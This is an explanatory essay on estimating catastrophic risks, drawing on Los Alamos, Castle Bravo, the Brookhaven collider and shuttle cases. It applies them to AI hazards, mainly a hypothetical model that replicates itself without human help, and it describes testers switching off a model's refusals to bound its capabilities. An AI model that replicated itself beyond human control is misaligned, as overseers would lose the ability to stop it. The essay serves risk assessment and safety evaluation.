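In 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split other atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of chain reactions in 1933, feared that one would make a bomb possible and wanted his colleagues to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi replied, "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts Fermi's explanation to another physicist, Isidor Rabi, that he meant there was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that this was not remote. On the Department of Defense's scale, a 10 percent probability counts as "frequent", and a "remote" one must be below 1 in 1,000.

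Fermi's figure was a judgement based on a physical argument. According to a history in Physics Today, he thought a splitting uranium nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen.

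The first self-sustaining chain reaction happened in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* credits Fermi with building what Szilard had invented. One success can't refute a 10% forecast, since one in ten such forecasts should come true. But the shortage of neutrons was partly an engineering problem, and people who wanted a chain reaction could work on it by purifying their materials and slowing the neutrons down. They also found a route to a bomb that, as Szilard recalled, neither he nor Fermi had thought of. A colleague wrote to Szilard that the reaction would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which might itself split.

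### Igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might start nitrogen fusion that would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists responded by comparing how fast colliding nitrogen nuclei release energy at a given temperature with how fast electrons in the hot air radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if energy is released faster than it is lost.

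Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in LA-602, a Los Alamos report from 1946, the year after the first bomb test. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. Even so, they found that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but only bombs much larger than those under consideration could have produced those temperatures.

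The report contains no probability of disaster. The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to the summary of her account in Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

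Hans Bethe, who had been a senior physicist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it, but thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck. The figure makes most sense as the highest risk Compton would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk that size would have meant nearly 7,000 deaths on average.

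Bethe's wording also varied. He told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, but he told Kent that no plausible explosion could reach the necessary conditions. A listener who remembered Fermi's "remote possibility" could not have told from the Senate testimony whether Bethe meant one in a hundred or practically zero. None of the hundreds of nuclear tests since then has ignited the atmosphere, though some used hydrogen bombs far more powerful than any bomb of 1945.

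### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a failed model. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

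The same laboratory, using similar physics, had correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, perhaps partly because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate yield they could get, so leaving out a reaction made their estimate wrong by a factor of two to four. Konopinski and his colleagues only wanted to know whether energy losses would exceed gains, and they deliberately overestimated the gains. That protected them from errors in the quantities they had considered, but would have protected them much less from a reaction they had overlooked.

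### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues express this problem as a formula. Let X mean that the harm occurs and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of X is the probability of X and A together plus the probability of X without A. Writing each of these as a conditional probability gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

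A safety report provides only P(X|A), the chance of harm if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of harm if it is wrong is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. To keep the total below two in a billion, the assessor would need a separate argument that the chance of harm is below one in a million even if the first argument is wrong.

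A mistake in the reasoning could mean that the true risk is higher or lower, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ can fall only very slightly, while it could rise a great deal. A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate of 10%.

Retraction and error rates give some evidence of how often expert arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of its statistical results. Many of these errors would not change a conclusion, so the rates don't translate directly into P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound. But they suggest that 1 in 1,000 is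 too low an estimate of P(not A) for a long and unfamiliar argument.

Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately about an argument's theory, model and calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was wrong. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 was far more powerful than predicted because the model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a simple calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an argument has a 0.1% chance of a wrong theory, a 1% chance of a wrong model and a 1% chance of a calculation error, it has about a 2% chance of containing at least one of these faults.

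Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

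A more serious weakness is that P(X|not A) is usually a guess. If one assessor chooses 1 in 1,000 and another chooses 1 in a million, their totals will differ by almost as much as their guesses. The formula can therefore show that a very small estimate is not credible, but it cannot produce a precise one.

### The collider at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, before the experiments began, the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed strangelets in *Scientific American*. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A negatively charged strangelet might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but many reporters contacted Brookhaven with questions. The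 director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report, which they finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do damage, the stable lumps to be negatively charged, and the collisions to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely. As a natural experiment, it also cited the Moon, which has survived about 10²⁸ comparable collisions of iron nuclei from cosmic rays, though at lower energies. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

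Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a possible weakness in the lunar argument. Any strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon would move forward at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions that resemble supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet at RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

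Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed that this does not follow. If the true risk were at the limit, 500 million years of operation would cause one disaster on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. He also multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive. The table does the same for all the limits he discusses.

| Evidence and assumptions | Limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Average deaths if the risk were at the limit |
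|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, destruction over a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon, intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The first version of the panel's report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such reassurances and declined to state what risk would be acceptable. It also recalculated the lunar limits, which became ten times tighter. Kent complains that the government had approved the experiments partly based on the original version, and that Brookhaven apparently never sought new approval.

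Kent's own standard is far stricter. British radiation rules required regulators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaled in proportion to the world's population, that gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent accepts that the benefits of research might justify a looser standard, but doubts that anyone would have approved the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

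Kent's comparison treats an upper limit on the risk as the risk itself. He acknowledges that the limits are not estimates and that the true risk may be exactly zero, as current theory implies. His criticism therefore applies to the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence was reassuring by itself. The panel's theoretical case could still be good enough, and RHIC then ran for more than two decades without harming anyone.

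Ord and colleagues also question whether the limits themselves are right. The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far more than two in a billion. Additional arguments can reduce this risk if they rest on different assumptions. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes at CERN's larger collider would be harmless. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would have seen charged ones destroy stars or planets. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would rule out any that could consume the Earth quickly.

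If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. They share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher. Mangano still spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though nobody can be that sure of any argument.

### What survivors can infer

The Earth's survival for more than four billion years is weaker evidence than it seems that planet-sterilising natural disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that their own region had been lucky so far.

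A simple model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives the size of the bias. Suppose a catastrophe had probability P of happening in the past, and humans had probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories in which humans exist, the share that contain the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history alone would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q is 100%, there is no bias.

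Tegmark and Bostrom avoid observer selection bias mainly by using objects whose destruction would not have affected the Earth, such as distant planets and very old stars. This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, because nobody could observe it before being destroyed. For that case they use the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. Assuming that nature produces the triggering collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they limit the risk from accelerators to 10⁻¹² a year.

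In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that this reasoning contains a "fundamental error", because most disasters can strike a planet only after it forms. Its chance of surviving then depends on how long it has existed, so a late formation date is not evidence of how common such disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledged the loopholes Kent found, and their revised paper uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could sterilise a region before any planet forms there. Kent's other objection, which still applies, is that nature's margin over accelerators is a factor of ten under the RHIC panel's most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

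This correction matters only for harms that would leave nobody to record them, such as an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave plenty of witnesses, so the fact that no AI-assisted epidemic of that size has happened so far needs no correction.

The cases in this section are also a biased sample. Castle Bravo is famous because the prediction failed, and atmospheric ignition is famous because the whole world was at stake. Historians rarely write about routine estimates that proved right, and there are no assessments of hazards that nobody thought of. The failure rate among these cases is therefore a poor estimate of P(not A).

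### Reactors and the space shuttle

Reactors and spacecraft run repeatedly, so their operators can eventually check early risk estimates against the operating record. WASH-1400, a 1975 US government study, used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of severe reactor accidents because commercial reactors had little operating history. A review group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

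In 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The 1975 reactor safety study WASH-1400 had drawn attention to both small leaks and human error, so its diagrams of possible accidents were more useful for identifying dangers than its total risk estimates were for judging their size.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate and 39% at the engineers'.

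*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers' warnings before Challenger's last flight with warnings about AI. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and people who manage risks often have to rely on contested expert judgements. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Even a manager who gave 99% weight to the first figure and 1% to the second should have arrived at about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the managers' estimate.

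### Epidemics from the laboratory

In 1977, soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, the geneticist Robin Holliday estimated the danger by multiplying the probabilities of each step from a laboratory accident to an epidemic. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to this kind of work. This supports the judgement that the danger was small, but it is little evidence for or against his individual probabilities, since many different sets of probabilities would have predicted the same outcome.

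Researchers later disagreed about the risk of experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby multiplied the rate of accidental infections across many high-security laboratories by the chance that one infection would start a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had carried out such experiments, based his estimate on his own laboratory and lowered it for each of its precautions, such as protective equipment and vaccinated staff. The two estimates differed by many orders of magnitude.

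Most of the gap between the estimates came from the choice of reference class and the credit given for precautions. Fouchier could fairly say that an average laboratory was a poor model of his own. But multiplying the risk by a reduction factor for each precaution assumes that the precautions fail independently, and one careless employee can defeat several at once. An AI company makes the same assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of its refusals, monitoring and account bans.

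### Capabilities that people are trying to build

If the safety arguments about igniting the atmosphere at Los Alamos or creating a strangelet at Brookhaven had been wrong, a disaster would still have required the laws of physics to be unfavourable in a particular way, and nobody wanted one to happen. Companies, by contrast, spend heavily to overcome the obstacles behind arguments that AI models will not acquire some ability, so developers are likely to find and use any flaw in those arguments. P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument against it is wrong, is therefore much larger for the emergence of an AI capability than it was for the physicists' disasters.

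In an invented example, an assessor argues that no model will be able to replicate unaided before 2030 and calculates a 0.1% chance that one will. If the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the ability has a 50% chance of appearing in that case, the estimate rises to about 10%, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. The nuclear chain reaction is the closest precedent, because Fermi's objection described an obstacle that talented people then set about removing. The same reasoning applies less strongly to harm after a capability emerges, because far fewer people are trying to start an epidemic than to build a capable model.

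The cosmic-ray argument has no counterpart in AI, because no natural process has already tested the hazard. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limits do not generally cover disasters that become possible only after people develop certain technologies, such as engineered microorganisms. For replication, the nearest equivalent is ordinary malware, which has spread for decades without stopping the internet. But that malware cannot reason, so its record is weak evidence of what a capable model could do.

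The method used in LA-602 applies better to AI. An assessor can deliberately exaggerate a model's chances by switching off its refusals, supplying expert prompts and tools, and leaving some of the target's defences down. If the model still fails, the result is much stronger evidence for giving present models a low rating than an ordinary failed test. As with lithium-7, this protects only against possibilities the testers have thought of, so a new way of combining models or retrying failed steps could still make the result obsolete.

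Assessor A put the chance of a death from a replicating model below one in a million by considering only today's models. But suppose there is a 1% chance that testers have missed the ability to replicate in some existing model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death if they have. The formula then gives a probability of at least one in 100,000, which is "remote" rather than "improbable". A would need a separate argument for a smaller figure. The same allowance would hardly change assessor B's 1 in 200.

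AI companies have the same conflict of interest that Brookhaven had when it chose its panel, because they commission or write the assessments of their own work. Kent wanted the assessment to include experts with no stake in the experiments, and wanted the parties to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual one. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another try to demonstrate it, with each then criticising the other's work. A company could do this before choosing a likelihood category, and pay the second team the same whether or not it finds a flaw.

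## Giving a range instead of a single likelihood category

Suppose an assessor has to rate the hazard that a model replicates without human help and causes a death or a billion-dollar loss within three years. The assessor puts the chance that the capability emerges between 0.2 and 0.8, and the chance of harm if it does between 0.001 and 0.05. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.0002, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.04, 200 times as much. On the Department of Defense's scale, that range runs from "remote" through "occasional" to "probable". The evidence doesn't rule out any of these three categories, but the form has room for only one.

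Choosing the middle of the range doesn't settle the category, because there are two reasonable middles. The point halfway between the ends is 0.02, which is "probable". The geometric mean, which is 14 times the low end and a fourteenth of the high end, is 0.0028, which is "occasional". People also tend to avoid the extreme categories on any scale, whatever the evidence. The Society of Petroleum Engineers lists this "centering bias" among the known deficiencies of risk matrices.

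### Flaws in the grid

A risk matrix would cause problems even if everyone agreed on the category. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed matrices mathematically, measuring risk as probability multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different hazards often get the same rating. The Department of Defense's matrix rates any catastrophic hazard with a probability above 1 in 1,000 as "high", so a 0.2% chance of disaster gets the same rating as a 90% chance.

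A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a 1 in 500 chance of killing one person causes 0.002 deaths on average, and one with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 100,000 people causes 50. Both are catastrophic by the Department's definition, but the first is "occasional" and therefore a high risk, while the second is "remote" and only a serious risk, although it causes 25,000 times as many deaths on average. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which an earlier edition of the same standard puts two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

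Such errors are most common when severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild, as is roughly true of AI misuse. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the hazards at random. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each scale in half. A hazard is low if both values are in the bottom half, high if both are in the top half, and medium otherwise. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a hazard with values of 0.35 and 0.40 is "low" and has a size (probability times severity) of 0.14, while one with values of 0.10 and 0.65 is "medium" and has a size of 0.065. Every medium hazard in this set is smaller than every low one.

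Better rules for filling in the grid can prevent only some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's proofs, starts from his minimum requirement that every top-ranked hazard be larger than every bottom-ranked one. A line joining hazards of equal size slopes down across the grid, but the cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so some hazards of equal size always get different ranks. Cox's requirement implies that a top-ranked cell can never share an edge with a bottom-ranked cell, and that no cell in the lowest-probability row can have the top rank.

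The severity scale in these proofs has a maximum, but the Department's catastrophic column has no upper limit, so no single rank can suit every hazard in one of its cells. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, points out that when levels differ by orders of magnitude, the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest part of the possible risks, so its ratings are the most uncertain. Hazards that depend on undemonstrated capabilities often fall in or near that cell.

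### Lower and upper probabilities

An assessor who can't justify one number can give two, a lower and an upper probability. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed much of the theory of imprecise probability, interpreted them as prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if the harm occurs, the lower probability is the most a person would pay, in dollars, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Someone with a range of 0.0002 to 0.04 would buy below $0.0002, sell above $0.04 and do neither in between. An ordinary probability is the special case in which the two prices are equal. Subtracting each bound from 1 gives the bounds on the probability that the harm does not occur, which here are 0.96 and 0.9998.

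The two bounds summarise the set of probabilities the assessor hasn't ruled out, but the set can contain more information than its bounds. In the replication example, each member of the set combines a chance of emergence with a chance of harm afterwards. An assessor who thinks fast progress raises both might rule out combinations in which emergence is very likely and harm afterwards very unlikely. The set would then be smaller, but the bounds would still be 0.0002 and 0.04 because the lowest and highest combinations remain.

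For a quantity with many possible values, such as the date a capability emerges, the assessor can use a probability box, a pair of curves that bound the chance that the capability has emerged by each date. Suppose that chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 by the end of 2027, between 0.15 and 0.6 by the end of 2028, and between 0.2 and 0.8 by the end of 2029. If harm then occurs at a rate of 2% a year, the timed formula gives an added risk by the end of 2029 of 0.7% along the lower curve and 2.7% along the upper one. Any forecast that stays inside the box gives a figure between those two.

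### Building the bounds

The lower and upper bounds on the probability that a capability emerges can come from methods that use different evidence. In the earlier worked examples, counting doublings of computing power gave a 23% chance of emergence within three years, and a company's forecast, widened to allow for past forecasting errors, gave 72%. The assessor can start with these two figures as the bounds.

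The assessor can leave out the 4% estimate from Laplace's rule, because its count starts in 1956 and so includes decades in which no model could have replicated itself. Extending METR's time horizons makes emergence by late 2029 nearly certain if success on software tasks carries over to replication and the guessed thresholds are right. An assessor who believes both should raise the upper bound to almost 1. Adding a method can widen the range but never narrow it, so the assessor should record why they kept or dropped each one.

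The assessor then has to widen the bounds for model error, using the same weighted average that Ord and colleagues apply to a single probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both methods are flawed, in which case the chance of emergence could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower bound becomes 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.21, and the upper bound becomes 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.75. Rounding outward gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

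In an earlier example, unprompted copying added 0.1% a year to the chance of harm after emergence, and criminals added 2%. An assessor who suspects that criminals would prefer easier methods could include only the 0.1% in the lower bound and both figures in the upper bound. If 1.67 years remain on average after emergence, the bounds are 0.17% and 3.4%. If there is again a 10% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and the chance of harm would then be at most 15%, the bounds become 0.15% and 4.6%, which round outward to 0.001 and 0.05. The 15% is a guess, and the upper bound is sensitive to it. If the assessor allowed any chance up to 100%, the upper bound would be 13%, and the hazard could be "frequent".

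To multiply two ranges of probabilities, the assessor multiplies the two lower bounds and then the two upper bounds. The second range already assumes emergence, so emergence and harm don't need to be independent. But the method does assume that both probabilities could be at their lower bounds together, and both at their upper bounds together. If a high chance of emergence would prompt governments to strengthen their defences, for example, the two upper bounds might not be compatible, and the true range would be narrower. Finally, the assessor adds the lower and upper bounds on the baseline risk to the corresponding products.

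Ranges widen as the number of factors grows. Six factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 4 give a range whose top is 4,096 times its bottom. Using only two factors also makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from. In the replication example, the bounds on harm differ by a factor of 50 and the bounds on emergence by a factor of 4. Raising the upper bound on emergence to 1 would move the top of the final range only from 0.04 to 0.05.

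### The spread among 272 experts

A panel of experts can also provide bounds, but published panel results are easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The study recruited 272 experts for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 completed all three. It covered 24 AI risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

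For weapons and cyberattacks, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 21.0%, assuming no additional safeguards, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval describes how much the average might have differed with another sample of similar experts, so it is a poor choice for an assessor's lower and upper probability. With four times as many experts, it would be about half as wide, even if they disagreed just as much.

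Individual experts' estimates must be spread far more widely than the interval. Saeri and colleagues say that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and the interval gives a rough idea of how sharply. If all 84 panelists with expertise in this risk rated it, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The spread would be similar if three-quarters of the experts said 5% and the rest said 70%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the 21% can't be taken as a figure that most of the experts would accept.

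Part of the spread comes from the question, because the category covers everything from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, and experts could rate an outcome "catastrophic" on the basis of deaths, financial losses or political collapse. The average fell to 12% in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", but these were deliberately described only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical base rates, such as dangerous capabilities, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime.

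The panel's average estimate may also be too high. Its members were AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. An assessor who wants bounds from a panel should therefore take them from the individual answers, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles, and check them against a second panel with a different background.

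### Reporting the range

The same assessment of the replication hazard looks quite different depending on how the assessor reports it:

| Format | Entry |
|---|---|
| One category in the Department of Defense's matrix | "Remote", "occasional" or "probable" |
| Interval | 0.02% to 4% |
| IPCC scales | Very unlikely, low confidence |
| Probability with Aven's strength of knowledge | 0.3%, weak knowledge |
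| Likelihood Levels in "PRA for AI" | LL-5 to LL-7 |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities: "likely" means 66% to 100%, "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The likelihood categories overlap, so the whole replication range fits inside "very unlikely". But "very unlikely" would cover both a 1 in 5,000 chance and a 1 in 25 chance, and the scale doesn't distinguish between probabilities below 1%. A reader also can't tell from "low confidence" whether the true probability might be ten times higher.

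Terje Aven, a risk researcher, recommends giving a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it. In his scheme, knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or nobody understands the phenomenon well. It is strong only if none of these problems applies. The checklist is useful, but the knowledge behind almost any estimate for an undemonstrated capability would count as weak. In the replication example, both factors would get the same label, although one is uncertain by a factor of 4 and the other by a factor of 50.

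The "PRA for AI" framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power. Its Likelihood Levels run from LL-0, which is practically impossible, to LL-8, which starts at 1 in 10. Most levels cover a factor of ten, and the Department's "remote" corresponds to three of them. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision, and that broad bands reduce this impression. Assessors have to record the time period, the model versions they considered, their main assumptions and how sensitive the result is to those assumptions. With these details, assessors A and B would have noticed at once that they were rating different things.

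The framework still has some of the flaws that Cox described, because it combines the Likelihood Levels with six severity levels in a grid. It gives a 1 in 10 chance of one death a risk level of 4 and a 1 in 1,100 chance of 600 deaths a 3, although the second causes more than five times as many deaths on average. Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge the levels are also wrong. The framework lists rolling a double six three times in a row under LL-6, which covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which is two levels lower.

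The interval is the best of these formats for a hazard like this one, as long as the assessor also gives the bounds on each factor and a reason for each bound. An employer who needs a category for a database can still record "LL-5 to LL-7". If the database accepts only one category, the assessor should write the range in the comments.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would completely prevent a harm that costs 100. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average, so the safeguard is worth buying when p is above 0.01. The range from 0.0002 to 0.04 spans that threshold. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Adding a third option, a half-measure that costs 0.6 and halves the chance of harm, helps to show how the rules differ.

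| Option | Average cost if p = 0.0002 | If p = 0.01 | If p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-measure | 0.61 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |

**Maximin** selects the option whose worst average result anywhere in the range is best. The full safeguard has a worst average cost of 1, compared with 2.6 and 4 for the other options, so the company buys it.

**E-admissibility**, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is best when the probability is below 0.01, and the full safeguard is best when it is above 0.01. The half-measure is never best, so the rule excludes it and permits the other two.

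**Maximality**, which Walley favoured, excludes an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the set. The half-measure is better than the full safeguard at a probability of 0.0002 and better than doing nothing at 0.04. Neither alternative is better than the half-measure at every probability, so all three options remain.

Maximin always gives an answer, but in this example that answer depends only on the top of the range. The company would still buy the safeguard if it cost 2.5, although the range includes probabilities at which the harm would cost only 0.02 on average. Widening a range for model error usually raises the top, so under maximin a company spends more on the hazards it understands least. This is reasonable for a possible epidemic, but a company could not afford to do it for every hazard.

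The other two rules often leave the decision open, but the company still has to choose. It could take the option that is easiest to reverse, or pay for research that might settle the question. The range helps it choose which research to fund. If a study showed that the chance of harm after emergence was below 0.0125, the probability of harm could not exceed 0.01, and doing nothing would be best. Learning the exact chance of emergence would help much less, because for any value above 0.2, the range would still include probabilities above and below 0.01.

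### Objections to ranges

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must have sharp probabilities. He described two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. A person with a single probability for the claim will find at least one of the bets attractive. But a person whose range is 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse both, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range.

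A company could make the same mistake with insurance. If its probability range were 0.0002 to 0.04, E-admissibility would let it decline to buy cover of 100 for 1 and then decline to sell the same cover for 2, turning down a certain profit of 1.

Defenders of ranges reply that people should evaluate the two offers as one plan. Accepting both is better than refusing both whatever the probability, so all three rules forbid the plan of refusing both. Elga answers that once the first offer has gone, it has no effect on what the second pays, so it is hard to see why it should matter. This is a strong argument against ranges as an ideal of rational belief. It matters less for risk assessment, because the assessor reports what the evidence supports and someone else decides. That person can choose one number from the range and use it consistently across connected decisions.

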